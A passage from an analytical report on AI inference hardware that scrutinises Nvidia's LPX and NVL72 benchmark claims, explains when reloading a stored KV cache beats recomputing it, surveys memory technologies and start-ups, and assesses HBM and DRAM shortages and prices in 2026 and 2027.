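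Nvidia's announcement overstates the comparison by describing LPX as four times faster than the "nearest alternative platform", although Artificial Analysis compared it with services. A service's speed depends as much on the batch size its operator chooses as on its chips. The 870-token service might have run faster if its operator had served fewer users at once.

The calculation for Gemma gives a total of about 1,900 tokens per second for one Rubin GPU serving 28 users at this context length. Two of these GPUs would therefore produce more than the 3,431 tokens per second that the whole rack of 256 LPUs produced in the test. The rack served only one user and could surely have served others, so this comparison does not measure its capacity. But it shows why the 3,431 figure cannot support a claim about cost or energy.

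*Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that LPX will help eliminate the trade-off between throughput and response time, and cites the Artificial Analysis test in support. That test had only one user, so it can't support the claim. Supporting it would take a series of results with increasing numbers of users, in which each user's speed stayed high as total output rose.

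Other parts of the test are more convincing. Artificial Analysis counted tokens the same way for every service, which matters because models split text differently. It found almost the same speed, 3,382 tokens per second, with 10,000 tokens of context. For one user on a single Rubin GPU, the bandwidth calculation gives a 19% drop in speed between those two context lengths. LPX can therefore keep its speed through much of a long agent session, at least with a model this small. Artificial Analysis and Nvidia also found no loss of answer quality.

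It is unclear where the machine was. Tom's Hardware says that Google Cloud served the model, but Nvidia says the system was in its own data centers. Both could be true if Google's service passed the requests on to Nvidia.

Nvidia has published faster results for the same rack and model. In its own run of a coding benchmark, SPEED-Bench, the median speed was 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,500. A demonstration on stage reached 10,996, more than three times the 3,431 figure, though the presenter called the result "self-reported". Speculative decoding could produce such a spread, since code is easier to predict than ordinary text, but Nvidia doesn't say whether it used the technique in these tests. A buyer should use the 3,431 figure and treat the others as evidence of how much the text affects speed.

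For an agent that writes 5,000 tokens and spends a minute on software tests, moving from the 870-token-per-second service to LPX would save about 4 seconds out of 66. The saving is larger for agents that write a lot and rarely wait for tools, and the customers who run those agents are the ones who might pay a premium for LPX.

### The claim of 30 times the throughput per megawatt

In August, Nvidia reported that the NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous rack, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026), the comparison was with the GB300 NVL72 and used DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, an agent test from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The article does not give the speed each user received, the number formats, or whether the power figure covers the whole site.

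Hardware specifications alone explain only a small part of a thirtyfold gain. Memory bandwidth per GPU rose 2.4-fold from the previous-generation B200 to Rubin. But a modest hardware advantage can produce a very large ratio between benchmark results if the test requires a speed that the old chip can barely reach.

In the example calculation for Gemma, an operator promises every user a minimum speed and fits as many users on each GPU as that promise allows. Each user has 10,000 tokens of context.

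| Minimum speed, tokens per second | Users on one B200 | Users on one Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 97 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 5 | 39 | 7.8 |
| 240 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 300 | 0 | 20 | None |

Each system's hardware is the same in every row. At 240 tokens per second, reading the weights takes nearly all of the B200's time, so it can serve only one user. Rubin reads them in less than half the time and can use the rest to serve 28 more. At 300 tokens per second, the B200 cannot deliver the promised speed even to one user.

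A real operator would spread the model over several B200s to reach higher speeds, so the ratio would rise less steeply. Nvidia's result also reflects a different model, newer software and probably different number formats. The example shows that "up to 30 times" means little unless the buyer knows the speed at which Nvidia measured it, but it doesn't show that Nvidia chose an extreme speed.

The two figures in the claim are also an odd combination. Cost per token is the hourly cost of running a megawatt of equipment divided by the tokens it produces in that hour. If throughput per megawatt rose 30-fold and cost per token fell 35-fold at the same point on the curve, a megawatt of the new racks would have to cost about 14% less to run than a megawatt of the old ones. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that the two "up to" figures come from different points on the curve.

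Nvidia also states on its product page that the NVL72 produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, an earlier rack than the GB300. That figure is for the model Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The gain over the newer GB300 is larger, at 30 times, only because the two comparisons use different workloads. A buyer therefore can't apply either number to another job.

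On the same page, Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models when the NVL72 works with LPX. Its chart has five service tiers, priced from $0 to $150, with three different models and contexts from 32,000 to 400,000 tokens. The tiers don't form a single trade-off curve because the model and context change along with the speed. For a buyer, the measured AgentX result deserves more weight than this projection, and a curve for the buyer's own model deserves the most.

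### Public benchmarks

Two public benchmarks make it easier to compare vendors on equal terms. One is MLPerf Inference, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests themselves and submit results under shared rules, which set the models and a minimum accuracy. Some scenarios measure throughput with no limit on delay, and others require the system to answer within set times. MLPerf also separates systems that customers can get now from those that vendors expect to release soon.

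Companies choose whether to take part and which tests to enter. A vendor may be absent because its results were weak, its software was unfinished or it assigned its engineers to other work, so its absence doesn't prove that its chip is slow. The buyer can make running the same test under the same rules a condition of the purchase. Checking which entries include power measurements also helps, because output per megawatt can't be calculated from throughput alone.

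SemiAnalysis runs a public inference benchmark that plots throughput per GPU against speed per user. The curve shows the whole trade-off, which a single MLPerf score doesn't. The results depend on software that changes often, so buyers should compare curves from the same date. They should also check that both systems ran the same model in the same number format.

These benchmarks could also test JPR's rack claim. LPX offers some support for it, since Nvidia sells LPX as faster than the NVL72 for a single user, although it has only a quarter of the NVL72's 8-bit arithmetic speed. Among the other systems, Helios has the highest peak arithmetic speed per chip, followed by the NVL72 and then the TPU 8i. If measured output followed the same order across several jobs, at the same speed per user, that would cast doubt on JPR's claim.

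### Checks before accepting a vendor's figure

1. Write down the job before looking at any results: the model, the length of the input, the share of it that is already cached, the length of the output and the lowest speed users will accept.
2. Ask for total throughput at that speed. If the vendor offers only a maximum, ask for at least three points on the curve, including one with the system nearly full.
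3. Find out whether the figure is a measurement or a projection, who ran the test, and whether anyone else was using the machine.
4. Check the comparison system. It should run current software and the same model, and its operator should have tuned it for the same speed per user. A multiple over a vendor's own previous product can't rank that vendor against another.
5. Get the number formats for weights and caches, and ask whether the test used speculative decoding. Then compare the quality of the answers on the buyer's own material.
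6. Ask which tokens the vendor counted. For agents, keep cached input, new input and output separate.
7. For power and cost, ask what the figure includes. Recalculate the cost with the price actually on offer and a realistic share of idle time.
8. Date the specifications and put the important ones in the contract, since they can change as Rubin's bandwidth did.
9. Run a trial on the delivered system, or a rented one of the same kind, with recorded traffic from a busy hour. Measure how long complete tasks take, including the slowest tenth, since users notice those more than the median.

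## Ways to ease the memory limit

An operator whose inference service is short of memory can make room for more data, read the data faster or reduce how much the chips have to read. Software can make room and reduce reading on machines the operator already owns, so it is the cheapest place to start. Peddie (2026), in *Memory efficiency becomes AI’s constraint*, reports that Microsoft expects about $190 billion of capital spending in 2026. Getting 1% more work out of that much equipment would be worth nearly $2 billion. Most of the hardware options need new chips, and some exist only as designs.

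### Reusing a stored KV cache

Serving software usually deletes a conversation's KV cache when the GPU needs the space. If the lawyer returns after lunch with another question about the contract, the GPU has to run prefill on all 20,000 tokens again. An operator can avoid this by copying the cache to cheaper memory and loading it back when the user returns.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LMCache*, describe an open-source program that does this for the common serving systems:

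1. LMCache cuts the cache into chunks, each covering a few hundred tokens. It labels each chunk with a code calculated from the chunk's text and all the text before it.
2. It copies the chunks to the server's DRAM, a solid-state disk (SSD) or a storage server that many GPUs share.
3. When a new prompt arrives, it calculates the same codes and finds the longest stored stretch that matches the start of the prompt.
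4. It loads those chunks into GPU memory, and the GPU runs prefill only on the rest.

The label has to cover the earlier text because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If text near the start of a prompt changes, nothing stored after that point can be reused. One company that used LMCache cut the oldest text from long conversations to save space, and the share of its prompt tokens found in the cache fell from about 85% to 45%.

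Much of LMCache's speed comes from copying data in larger pieces. Serving systems divide GPU memory into pages of about 20 to 63 kilobytes, and copying them one at a time wastes most of the connection's bandwidth. LMCache loaded caches from DRAM at 400 gigabits per second, while vLLM's built-in feature reached 88.

Liu and colleagues tested the program on H100 servers with up to 500 gigabytes of DRAM for caches. At one request per second, the first token arrived 1.9 to 8.1 times sooner than on the other systems they tested. At equal delay, throughput was 2.3 to 14 times that of the best alternative. The simulated users in these tests kept asking about the same documents, which is close to ideal for reusing caches. In tests based on two companies' real traffic, the first token arrived 3.7 to 6.8 times sooner under heavy load.

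All the authors worked at Tensormesh, which sells a commercial service built on LMCache. Tensormesh also tested the software on eight AMD MI355 GPUs with a 300-gigabyte set of documents. Peddie reports in *Tensormesh turns GPU memory into software* that the wait for the first token fell from 3.4 seconds to under half a second.

These gains come mostly from skipping prefill. Reusing the cache adds capacity and saves computation, but it does not relieve the bandwidth limit on decode, because the GPU must first load the cache back into its own memory.

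### Who invested in Tensormesh

In its October release, Jon Peddie Research wrote that AMD, Nvidia and CoreWeave invested in the same KV cache company "within months of one another". The company, Tensormesh, announced the three investments on 27 May 2026 as part of a single $20 million round from AMD Ventures, CoreWeave, Nvidia's venture arm NVentures, Valley Capital Partners and Laude Ventures. Its only earlier funding was a $4.5 million seed investment in October 2025, which Laude Ventures led, according to TechCrunch's *Tensormesh raises $4.5M to squeeze more inference out of AI server loads*. AMD, Nvidia and CoreWeave may have signed at different times, but the public record shows no separate investments.

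Peddie concluded from the investments that memory management, rather than raw computing power, is now the bottleneck in the economics of inference. But $20 million from five investors, less than half an hour of Nvidia's revenue, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The conclusion also misreads the product, because cache reuse uses extra memory and storage to save computation. An operator with spare GPU computing capacity would have much less reason to buy it.

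### When loading a cache beats recomputing it

Loading is quicker than recomputing if

*fixed delay + cache bytes ÷ loading speed < new prefill tokens avoided ÷ prefill speed.*

In *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*, Ibrahim (2026) tested this rule on a commercial service that ran the model GLM-5.3 on servers with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. The cache takes 48.4 kilobytes per token, and one server can prefill 52,200 tokens per second. Storage must therefore deliver 2.53 gigabytes of cache per second to match the speed of recomputing it. The service's shared store delivered at most 1.71 gigabytes per second. A prompt of about 16,000 tokens took 0.31 seconds to recompute and 0.88 seconds to load.

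Splitting the store across eight server programs raised the speed to 10.76 gigabytes per second. Each load also has a fixed delay of about 0.33 seconds for lookups, scheduling and coordination between GPUs. The table applies the formula to longer prompts.

| Prompt, tokens | Recompute | Load at 1.71 GB/s | Load at 10.76 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,390 | 0.31 s | 0.79 s | 0.40 s |
| 50,000 | 0.96 s | 1.75 s | 0.55 s |
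| 100,000 | 1.92 s | 3.16 s | 0.78 s |
| 200,000 | 3.83 s | 5.99 s | 1.23 s |

Recomputing is faster than loading from the slow store in every row, but loading from the fast store is faster than recomputing from about 22,500 tokens. The table uses a constant prefill speed, so it understates the time needed to recompute very long prompts, where attention takes a growing share of the work.

A slow cache can delay requests more than the table suggests. When the operator first switched on the shared store, the time for the slowest 1% of requests with 16,000-token prompts rose from 3.96 to 17.3 seconds, so the operator switched it off. In a replay where the store held nearly every prompt, requests had to wait for one another's cached data to load. The slowest 1% took 83 seconds, and the GPUs were busy only 7% of the time. Faster storage and repairs to LMCache cut the 83 seconds to 0.67. Ibrahim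 ran each test only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

For the lawyer's contract, with Gemma on a Rubin GPU, the cache is 2.5 gigabytes and recomputing it takes 0.11 seconds, so loading it is faster only if storage delivers more than 22 gigabytes per second. Loading it would take 0.05 seconds from DRAM at LMCache's 400 gigabits per second, but 0.25 seconds from an SSD reading 10 gigabytes per second. At 100,000 tokens, the cache is 9 gigabytes and recomputing it takes about 1.2 seconds, most of it spent on attention. Loading it from the SSD is slightly faster, at 0.9 seconds. With a fixed delay like the one Ibrahim measured, recomputing would be faster than loading from DRAM for the contract and from the SSD for the longer prompt.

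The required speed is higher for faster GPUs and lower for models with smaller caches. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) expresses the threshold as a share of the prompt instead. With a small Llama model and an SSD, reuse was worthwhile if the store already held at least 77.8% of an 8,000-token prompt or 7.8% of an 80,000-token one, which is about 6,200 tokens in both cases. An operator of that system could skip the SSD for shorter matches.

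*Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) describes a scheduler that loads part of a cache and recomputes the rest. It recomputes more when storage is slow.

#### The price of storage

Ray, Feamster and Jiang (2026), in *An Internet for the KV Cache*, argue that moving caches between data centers can now be cheaper than recomputing them. They put the cache for 100,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1 gigabyte. Sending it over a 10-gigabit internet link takes 0.8 seconds and costs $0.09, while they estimate that recomputing it on eight B200 GPUs takes about 15 seconds and costs $0.47. (Jiang is also Tensormesh's chief executive.)

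Fifteen seconds looks far too long for recomputing the cache. The model uses 49 billion weights per token, so eight B200s at their peak 8-bit speed would finish the weight arithmetic in less than 0.3 seconds. If the B200s processed this model as fast as Ibrahim's server processed GLM-5.3, recomputing would take about 2 seconds and cost about $0.06, which is less than the transfer fee. An operator should measure prefill speed before paying to move caches between clouds.

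Ray and colleagues estimate that keeping this model's cache in Amazon's S3 storage service costs less than recomputing it if the user returns within about 26 days, and more if the user returns later.

SSDs also wear out. In *Gandalf*, a 2026 study of coding-agent sessions, a 1-terabyte drive lasted four months under an ordinary policy for choosing what to keep. *Gandalf* proposes a more selective policy that extends this to 17 months but adds 0.12 seconds to the average load. DRAM does not have this problem but fills up quickly. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) cites tests in which only about 20% of lookups found their data in DRAM, even though it had room for 40% of all the blocks.

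### Giving the chip less to read

A smaller cache takes up less space, loads faster and uses less bandwidth at every decode step. Model designers have shrunk the cache mostly by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. According to Patel and Singh, a 128,000-token conversation takes 68.7 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, which has no sharing, and 17.2 gigabytes with the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which does. DeepSeek's method compresses keys and values together, making the cache roughly a tenth the size of one in a model without sharing.

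An operator can't easily add these features to a finished model, but can choose a model that has them. An operator can also compress a model's weights without outside help. One established method, GPTQ, reduces each weight to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, and needs only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion weights. Most of the effort goes into testing whether the answers are still good enough for the job.

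### More HBM and high-bandwidth flash

Chip makers can add HBM by using more stacks, which increases both capacity and bandwidth, or taller stacks, which increases only capacity. Rubin's eight stacks hold 36 gigabytes each, and Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 64 gibibytes per stack for HBM4. Eight stacks of that size would almost double Rubin's current capacity without increasing its bandwidth. Adding HBM is the most mature hardware option, but DRAM progress is slowing. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a DRAM chip every three to six years, but the quadrupling that began in 2014 will take more than ten.

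High-bandwidth flash applies the stacking method to flash memory, the kind in SSDs. SanDisk proposed it and SK Hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson give these rough figures:

| | High-bandwidth flash stack | HBM4 stack | Ordinary DRAM module | Low-power DRAM module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Read speed, GB per second | 1,638 | 1,638 | 51 | 51 |
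| Read speed per watt, GB per second | Over 20 | 41 | 4 | 17 |
| Delay before data arrives | Microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Tolerance for repeated writing | Low | High | High | High |

Flash suits weights, which do not change during inference and can be read in large blocks. It could also hold reference material that changes slowly, such as a code library. It is a poor choice for a live KV cache because decode writes to the cache with every token, which would wear out the flash. A processor would still need some HBM or DRAM as well as flash.

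At 4 bits, a 2-trillion-parameter model would fit in two high-bandwidth flash stacks instead of 21 HBM4 stacks. But each flash stack reads no faster than an HBM4 stack, so reading all the weights would take 0.3 seconds from flash and 0.03 seconds from HBM4. A large batch on a mixture-of-experts model reads nearly all the weights at every step, so with flash each user would get about three tokens per second. For a single user whose token needed only 5% of the weights, the read would take 15 milliseconds. High-bandwidth flash therefore looks best for very large models with few users at a time, or for keeping many rarely used models ready. Ma and Patterson present it as a research direction, with open questions about software and about how much ordinary memory to pair with it.

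### Moving the arithmetic closer to the memory

Shorter paths between memory and processor use less energy and leave room for more connections, which raises bandwidth.

In processing-in-memory, the manufacturer puts small processors on the memory chip. Ma and Patterson estimate 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. But each processor can access only its own bank of 32 to 64 megabytes, so software would have to split Gemma's 30.7 gigabytes of weights into roughly 500 to 1,000 pieces that rarely need to exchange data. The arithmetic circuits are also slower and less efficient because the factory has to make them with a process meant for DRAM.

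Processing-near-memory puts the processor and memory on separate chips close together. The gain in bandwidth per watt is smaller, at 2 to 5 times, but each piece can be around 16 to 32 gigabytes, so Gemma would need only one or two. Marvell's Structera, for example, attaches processors to ordinary DRAM modules.

Stacking memory directly on a processor is one form of this. The simpler version puts arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three. Custom stacks with denser connections could also raise bandwidth. Heat is the main obstacle, because a stack has less surface area for cooling. Designers can limit the heat by running the arithmetic circuits slowly, which has little effect on decode speed when memory is the bottleneck.

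Patel and Singh call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term response to the memory problem, while Ma and Patterson prefer processing-near-memory for data centers. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, since many papers use "processing-in-memory" for both. Even so, extra bandwidth is useless if programmers can't divide a model to fit it. Samsung, SK Hynix and the start-up UPMEM have all built processing-in-memory chips, but ordinary GPUs with HBM still run most AI workloads.

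### What the four chip designers propose

Jon Peddie Research names four chip designers alongside Tensormesh as companies working on memory. They are at very different stages.

**SambaNova** has working chips. Its SN50 is a dataflow chip, meaning software lays out a model's operations across the chip and each unit passes its results straight to the next. This avoids trips to memory for intermediate results, but the chip must still fetch the weights and KV cache, so a buyer also needs to know its memory bandwidth and capacity. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) reports a November demonstration in which Intel GPUs ran prefill and SN50 chips ran decode. *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase chose the SN50 and an older SambaNova system in July.

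A rack holds 16 of the chips and draws 20 kilowatts, which is low enough for air cooling. The server maker Supermicro is planning for 10,000 chips, but Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026) found no price, shipping date or benchmark for the combined system. In SambaNova's own analysis of six setups, decode took 75 to 97% of inference time, but the share depends on how time is counted. In the lawyer's example, decode takes about 98% of the wait but only 40% of the chip time.

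**Semidynamics**, a Barcelona company, has a test chip. Its memory system, Gazzillion, keeps many data requests in progress at once so that a processor can keep working during long waits for data. An HBM4 stack with a delay of 100 nanoseconds needs about 0.16 megabytes of requests in progress to run at full speed. A flash stack with a delay of two microseconds would need 20 times as much. The method helps a chip reach its memory's rated bandwidth but cannot raise that rating. It could make slower, more plentiful memory usable, and Semidynamics (2026) says it wants to reduce the effect of high-end memory shortages.

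The company sent a first 3-nanometer design to the factory in December 2025. Design & Reuse reported that a production version would follow later in 2026 and that boards and racks were planned around it. The memory maker SK Hynix has invested in the company, according to Pulse 2.0's *Semidynamics*.

**Euclyd**, based in Eindhoven, has published only projections for its chip. Bits&Chips' *Silicon Hive veterans launch ultra efficient AI infrastructure* described the architecture as "in advanced design". Each package would combine 16,384 small processors with 1 terabyte of custom memory. That memory would deliver 8,000 terabytes per second, over 400 times Rubin's bandwidth. IO+'s *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem* puts the power draw of a 32-package rack at about 125 kilowatts.

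Those figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the rack used all its power for memory, the memory would need to deliver about 2,000 gigabytes per second per watt, 50 times the figure for HBM4 and far more than Ma and Patterson expect from processing-in-memory. The memory may rarely run at full speed, or the bandwidth figure may include transfers inside the chips. Buyers should ask Euclyd which explanation is correct and wait for measurements. In September, Euclyd (2026) announced a funding round of more than €200 million, co-led by Samsung, another memory maker.

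**Imagination** is a British company that licenses processor designs to chip makers, which means its designs reach buyers only through other companies' products. Jon Peddie Research's release mentions Imagination but doesn't describe its approach to memory, so it gives no details to check.

### Long contexts, very large models and small devices

For long contexts, the choice of model matters most, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores much less per token than Gemma. If users return to the same documents, the next step is reuse from DRAM, then from SSDs for the longest prompts. Reuse doesn't speed up a single long answer, but processing-near-memory eventually could, by raising bandwidth.

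For very large models, the first priority is memory capacity. Operators can already compress the weights to 4 bits and spread them over the HBM of several chips. If high-bandwidth flash reaches the market, it would reduce the number of chips needed, mainly for services with small batches.

Phones and other small devices cannot use HBM. One low-power DRAM module holds 16 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model fills the module at 16 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits it takes 4 gigabytes and can produce up to about 13 tokens per second. Processing-in-memory is more plausible on these devices than in a data center, because a small model with one user is easier to divide and battery life makes bandwidth per watt more valuable. With 5 to 10 times the bandwidth at the same power, the limit would rise to between 64 and 128 tokens per second.

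## How to tell whether memory supply is holding the industry back

In late 2026, memory makers could not meet demand from AI customers. Prices had risen steeply, and Samsung and SK hynix had already committed all the HBM they expected to make in 2027. This supports the second meaning of "memory sets the pace", that there is not enough memory to build systems with.

A memory shortage does not prove that memory limits how many AI systems get built. AI companies might outbid phone and laptop makers for memory, then build as many systems as their processors, packaging and electricity allow. If memory is the limit, chip makers should be using less of it per chip, or other parts should be sitting unused for lack of it. Launches and product designs are therefore useful evidence, along with prices, order books and memory makers' statements.

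### Contract prices

Large buyers mostly pay negotiated contract prices, which change more slowly than open-market prices. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, publishes the best-known forecasts of these prices. The table's figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), and the later ones from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

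| Quarter | Rise in ordinary DRAM prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | about 80% |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% |
| Q4 2026, forecast | 10–15% |
| Q1 2027, forecast | 5–10% |
| Q2 2027, forecast | 3–8% |
| Q3 2027, forecast | 0–5% |
| Q4 2027, forecast | 0–5% |

Together, the three rises in 2026 would almost triple the price. 东方财富网 puts the fourth-quarter rise at about 20%, which would bring the combined increase to a full tripling. The 2027 forecasts would add another 8 to 31%. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, which fits the low end of TrendForce's range.

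Slower price growth doesn't necessarily mean that the memory shortage is easing. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 蘇 (2026) reports that server memory is still short and that long-term contracts limit how much some sellers can raise prices. A fall in contract prices would be much better evidence of relief.

TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte (Sean 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). HBM4 alone would go from at least $2.05 per gigabit to between $3 and $5.50. HBM4's share of shipments would also grow from 31% to 51%, but at 2026 prices that shift would raise the average by only about 7%, so nearly all of the increase would come from higher prices for the same kind of memory.

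The increase is also much faster than the 1.35-fold rise in HBM's cost per gigabyte that Ma and Patterson found for 2023 to 2025. HBM's cost per unit of bandwidth rose by the same factor over that period, while the cost of standard DDR4 memory fell to 54% of its 2022 level per gigabyte and 45% per unit of bandwidth.

Memory makers' profits have risen even faster than their sales, so most of the recent price increases reflect scarcity rather than the difficulty of making taller stacks. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Samsung's chip business kept 72%, based on the figures in Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

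### What share of an accelerator's cost is memory

Rubin's 288 gigabytes of HBM4 are 2,304 gigabits, and the MI455X's 432 gigabytes are 3,456. At TrendForce's prices, the memory costs roughly:

| Price per gigabit | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, $2.05 | $4,700 | $7,100 |
| 2027, $3.00 | $6,900 | $10,400 |
| 2027, $5.50 | $12,700 | $19,000 |

Another set of prices gives similar results. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korea Economic Daily report that the price of a 36-gigabyte stack could rise from $600 in 2026 to $1,300 in 2027. The cost of Rubin's eight stacks would then rise from $4,800 to $10,400.

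Nvidia does not publish what the rest of the GPU, apart from memory, costs to make. If the processor dies, packaging and testing cost $5,000, memory is about 49% of the total production cost in 2026 and 58 to 72% in 2027. If they cost $10,000, memory is 32% in 2026 and 41 to 56% in 2027. A reasonable estimate of memory's share in 2026 is therefore a third to a half.

Memory is a much smaller share of what customers pay, because chip makers add large margins. *高盛存储专家会* (许, 2026), an account of a Goldman Sachs webinar with a TrendForce analyst, reports a forecast that HBM sales will grow by more than 230% in 2027 to over $200 billion. That implies sales of about $61 billion in 2026, or 15% of the $396 billion that Gartner expected in April for AI chips, HBM and networking parts combined. The price increase would add between $160,000 and $570,000 to Nvidia's costs for one 72-GPU Rubin rack in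 2027. Nvidia could pass this on to customers or accept a lower margin.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) gives a far higher share for the largest cloud companies. It estimates that all DRAM and flash memory, including the memory inside servers and SSDs, will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% figure looks too high. TrendForce expected total spending to rise by 50% in 2027, so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9%. Yet in November the firm forecast that AI chip shipments would rise by 54% in 2027, and those chips need buildings, networks and power equipment.

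### Sold-out capacity and what the makers say

In October 2025, SK hynix had customers for all the memory it expected to make in 2026, according to fnnews' *'Record 11.4 Trillion' SK hynix to Begin Supplying HBM4 from Q4 (Comprehensive)* (2025). A year later, the company said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, according to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026).

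SK hynix's claim to be "sold out" includes deals still under discussion. Its long-term contracts with 14 customers cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers who fear a shortage may also ask several suppliers for the same memory, so the total requested can overstate demand. The signed contracts are stronger evidence of demand because they include deposits.

Samsung has sold all its 2027 HBM and is still receiving requests for more. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that Samsung has long-term memory contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten others. Samsung aims to have 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) describes that share as already committed, which overstates how much Samsung has committed so far.

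Micron, the third large maker, had sold all its 2026 HBM, according to Hart. A headline on the news site that published 许's article says Micron expects tighter supply in 2027 and 2028 and is expanding HBM production at four sites.

Samsung expects the shortage to continue in 2028, but SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Both memory makers benefit if customers believe them, and both made these forecasts in the same month that the industry was finishing its HBM price talks for 2027.

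Nvidia has no such interest in exaggerating a shortage, so its purchases are better evidence. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, which it attributes mainly to multi-year memory purchases. The $111 billion increase slightly exceeded its data center revenue for the quarter.

A reported fall in supply may not mean that total output is falling. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. But 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*, reports that SK hynix expects to ship around 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third. Total output is very unlikely to fall as much as Han's sources expect, so they may be describing the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

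### HBM4 approval and changes to chip designs

A memory maker can't sell HBM4 for a new processor until the chip company has tested and approved it, a step called qualification. Qualification no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Nvidia has shipped Rubin and AMD has shipped the MI455X, so each must have approved at least one supplier's HBM4. SK hynix says it is delivering its 12-layer HBM4 on schedule, with better yields than planned, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. HBM4 made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter. Samsung's next version, HBM4E, passed Nvidia's qualification in October, according to a headline on HardverFokusz.hu, and is due to enter mass production in the first half of 2027.

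A delayed launch would be a clear sign of a shortage, but chip companies can avoid a delay by changing the product. 董 cites press reports that Nvidia lowered its HBM4 bandwidth requirement and moved some products from 12-layer to 8-layer stacks to ease supply. The lower requirement may explain the 13% cut in Rubin's listed bandwidth. Slower HBM4 is easier to make, so more of each maker's output can qualify.

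Shorter stacks make the supply of DRAM go further. The dies in two 12-layer stacks are enough for three 8-layer ones. If each layer holds 3 gigabytes, a GPU with eight of the shorter stacks has 192 gigabytes instead of 288, while its bandwidth can stay the same. In the earlier example of Gemma 4 31B with 10,000 tokens per user, the smaller GPU would hold 97 users instead of 155. But each decode step would be shorter, so the GPU's output would fall by only about 6%, from 10,300 to 9,700 tokens per second. With the same number of DRAM dies, Nvidia could make 50% more GPUs, which together would produce about 40% more output.

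The trade is worse for models that barely fit, since operators would have to spread them over more GPUs. Shorter stacks also cost more per gigabyte, because each stack needs its own base die, the chip at the bottom that handles signals. 许 puts the premium at 5 to 10%. Even so, TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM4 to overtake 12-layer in the second half of 2027. Chip companies would have little reason to give up a third of their memory if they could buy all they wanted at a tolerable price, so the expected shift is some of the best evidence that memory supply is limiting how many AI chips they can build.

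AMD is more exposed because it sells its chip partly on capacity. The HBM in two MI455X chips would be enough for three Rubins.

### Why more HBM means less ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same kind of silicon wafer in the same factories. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, because its dies must leave room for thousands of vertical connections and a fault in one layer can spoil a whole stack.

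Each gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The wafers used for one Rubin GPU's memory could have produced 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for more than 50 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Samsung plans to use nearly 30% of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2027, according to another headline on 许's news site. Because HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, that 30% would yield only about 10 to 12% of the gigabytes Samsung produces.

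The shortage of ordinary DRAM, which HBM helped to create, also raises the price of HBM. When ordinary DRAM becomes more expensive, a maker earns more from using a wafer for it, so HBM buyers have to pay more to keep their share. SK hynix expects its 2027 contracts to narrow the gap in profitability between the two.

Phone and laptop makers are likely to lose out first. TrendForce forecasts that server shipments will rise by 21% in 2027, while smartphone shipments fall by 7.8% and laptop shipments by 10.6%.

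#### How long a new plant takes

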